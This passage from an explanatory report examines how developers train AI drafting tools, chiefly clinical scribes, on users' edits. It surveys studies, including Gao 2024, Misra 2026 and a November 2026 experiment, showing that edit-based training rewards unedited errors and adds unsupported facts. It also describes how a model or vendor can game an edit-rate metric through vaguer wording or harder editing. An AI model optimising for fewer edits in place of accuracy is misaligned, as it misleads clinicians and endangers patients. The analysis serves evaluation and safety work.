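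| Learning a user's taste reduces edits | Observed with simulated users |
| Training on raw edits makes a model add unsupported facts | Observed with simulated edits |
| Vendors use vaguer wording or make editing harder | Inferred |
| Reviewers make token edits or avoid needed ones | Inferred |

### How edits become training data

Suppose that x is the source material, y is the AI draft and y′ is the final version. Write π(y′ | x) for the probability that the model gives to the final version. Developers can use these texts in several ways:

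- Imitation trains the model to write the final version by raising log π(y′ | x).
- Preference learning trains it to favour the final version over the draft. A common method raises log σ(β[r(y′) − r(y)]), where r is how much the log-probability of a text has risen since training began, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.
- Reinforcement learning can treat the edit distance between y and y′ as a cost and train the model to lower it.
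- Preference inference leaves the model unchanged. Software describes the user's taste in words and adds the description to the model's instructions.

The metformin line shows what the three training methods would learn from each reviewer:

| Reviewer | Imitation | Preference learning | Edit distance as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, corrected the dose | Write 850 mg | 850 mg is better than 500 mg | The draft was slightly wrong (1 word) |
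| B, rewrote in shorthand | Write shorthand, with 500 mg | Shorthand is better than full sentences | The draft was very wrong (8 words) |
| C, changed nothing | Write 500 mg | Nothing | The draft was perfect |

In case C, the reviewer leaves an error in the draft and changes nothing, so the draft y and the reviewed version y′ are identical. The case provides no training signal for preference learning, because the reward difference r(y′) − r(y) is always zero. Imitation and edit distance both count the remaining error as correct.

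*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for inferring a user's preferences from their edits. For each new document, the software finds similar past documents and combines the preferences it inferred from them. If the user then edits the draft substantially, a language model writes a new description of the preference behind the edits, such as "bullet points". The user can read and correct these descriptions. In two tests of 200 documents each, one on summaries and one on emails, this method had the lowest total edit distance of the methods compared.

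GPT-4 simulated the user in these tests, following a list of preset preferences. It left a draft unchanged if the draft matched them, so a summary with a false statement in the right style could score zero, the best possible result. The method also treats a very light edit as confirmation that it has inferred the user's preferences correctly, so a reviewer who signs without reading would confirm whatever it had inferred.

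In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on the same two tasks. They trained a small Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, again with a language model as the user. One simulated user applied all of its preferences to every draft, and another applied only some of them each time. They tested every model with the first user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

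| Training method | Summaries, thorough user's edits | Summaries, partial user's edits | Emails, thorough user's edits | Emails, partial user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

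Imitation did much better on summaries when the training edits came from the thorough user. A partial edit improves the draft but still leaves a poor example to copy. Many clinicians probably make partial edits, fixing the worst sentence and signing. Preference learning assumes only that the final version is better than the draft, but on summaries from the thorough user it did worse than no training. Switching to whichever model was getting the fewest edits was never the best method, though it was always close.

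Misra and colleagues analysed reinforcement learning on edit distance mathematically but did not test it, because it was difficult to implement. They define a good response largely by how little users edit it. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but a faulty draft also looks good if the reviewer misses the error.

### Why heavy editors dominate

If a developer adds up the edit distances from all users and trains a model to lower the total, the people who edit most have the most influence. This effect could be large, judging by the clinicians that Cho and colleagues studied at Irvine. The 28 high-intensity editors, who the researchers think were probably restructuring whole drafts, cut an average of 133.2 everyday terms per note section, compared with 16.5 for the 175 moderate editors.

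If every clinician contributed the same number of sections, the high-intensity editors would account for 28 × 133.2 = 3,730 of every 6,617 terms cut, or 56%, although they are 13.5% of the clinicians. An update that reduced their cuts by 10% would lower the total even if it increased the moderate editors' cuts by 12%. The developer would then record an improvement even though most clinicians had more editing to do.

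Dividing each edit distance by the length of the draft would help if heavy editors have longer drafts. Dividing by the clinician's usual amount of editing would reduce heavy editors' influence more, but it would also reduce the influence of those who edit a lot because they catch more errors.

Training by imitation has a related problem, because people with more documents supply more examples. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot had between 10 and 809 notes each, so without weighting, one physician's habits could count about 81 times as much as another's. A developer can limit the number of notes from each physician, though this discards data.

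### The November 2026 experiment

Jeong and colleagues estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes in the Abridge corpus contain at least one ungrounded edit. They then tested what happens when a model learns to imitate such edits.

No public collection of real clinicians' edits was available, so the researchers simulated them using MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Three small open models drafted hospital courses from patients' earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft, first to match the facts in the summary the patient's clinician had written, then to match its style. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable.

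The researchers then trained each model to imitate the edited texts. The table shows the results of training on the raw edits. The first measure is overlap with the medical concepts in clinicians' summaries, from 0 to 1. The second is a rating of factual accuracy, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Overlap before | Overlap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
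| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

The trained models wrote summaries that looked more like clinicians' work but had less support in the patients' records. Two other measures of factual support also fell for all three models. A developer who tracked only the overlap would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in factual support.

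The researchers used their automatic tagger to find and undo the ungrounded edits, then repeated the training. The models kept much of the improvement in overlap, with little or no loss of factual support. Support rose steadily as they undid more of these edits, which is good evidence that the edits had caused the problem. Qwen's summaries also grew from an average of 109 words to 220, and a longer summary has more room for mistakes.

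In another version, the researchers also undid edits that the tagger classed as personal, its least reliable label. This gave Qwen and Llama their best scores for factual support but reduced their agreement with clinicians' summaries, so some of the "personal" edits were probably useful.

Eight nurse practitioners compared summaries from before and after training for 10 admissions:

| Training data | Trained model's summary equally or better supported |
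|---|---|
| Ungrounded edits undone | 9 of 10 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits undone | 6 of 10 |

In 8 of the 10 admissions, the summary written before training on raw edits was better supported than the one written after. Ten admissions are too few to establish which filter is better, but the results support the main finding that training on raw edits does harm.

The size of that harm may differ in practice. GPT-5.5 made an average of 11 or 12 content changes to each draft because it had to match the clinician's whole summary. A doctor who corrects two details and signs would add fewer unsupported facts. But training on the clinicians' original summaries produced a similar pattern, so the risk applies to training on any text written by someone who knew more than the model, whether or not it began as an AI draft.

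The researchers have a commercial interest in this work. Five of the six list an affiliation with Abridge, and the company helps fund the sixth's laboratory. Abridge would benefit from a method that makes its edits safe to use, although the finding that raw edits can damage a model is unflattering to a company that collects them. Outsiders can't check the 45% estimate because Abridge's corpus is private.

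Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes a programme that compares AI-drafted police reports with the versions officers submit, in order to find improvements. Officers add details such as court dates, previous offences and lists of stolen property, much of which the camera may never have recorded. Axon uses a language model to summarise these edits. Before acting on the summaries, the company would need to separate details the software left out of the draft from those that were never in the recording.

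### Using edits safely

Despite these risks, developers have good reasons to use edits. Clinicians produce them as part of their work, at no extra cost to the developer, and have a stake in getting the document right. Oberst, Liang and Lipton, in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, say that Abridge's software processes hundreds of thousands of visits a week. Paying experts to label drafts on that scale would be far too slow. In the November experiment, the models learned something about what clinicians include even from the raw edits.

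Developers should filter both edits and unedited drafts before training on them. Undoing ungrounded edits will also remove corrections of misheard doses, but developers can use those corrections to improve the speech recognition. If C signed the metformin line unedited after two seconds, training a model to imitate the signed note will reinforce the model's mistake.

Accuracy needs a separate check because an edit-based score can't show when training has made the drafts worse. Abridge supplements edit data with other checks, according to Oberst and colleagues. Before a release, clinicians compare notes from the old and new systems without knowing which is which. The company then gives the new system to a small group of specially trained users and continues to audit notes after the full release.

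Hospitals can ask for similar checks in their contracts. CHAI recommends measuring the share of notes with a clinically significant error, but its list of metrics for AI scribes does not include an edit rate. It calls for a safety review whenever a finalised note contains an error that could cause moderate or severe harm. It also recommends that contracts forbid training on clinical data unless the hospital explicitly approves. A hospital could approve training on the condition that the vendor filters out ungrounded edits.

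No vendor, reviewer or model should be rewarded for the unedited share alone. A hospital that wants to pay for better drafts can base payment on the errors that audits find and, as Schelfhout suggests, investigate when the edit rate is unusually high or low or changes suddenly. If the unedited share rises from 15% to 40% while audits find as many errors in the drafts as before, the vendor may have saved clinicians some retyping but hasn't earned a bonus for accuracy.
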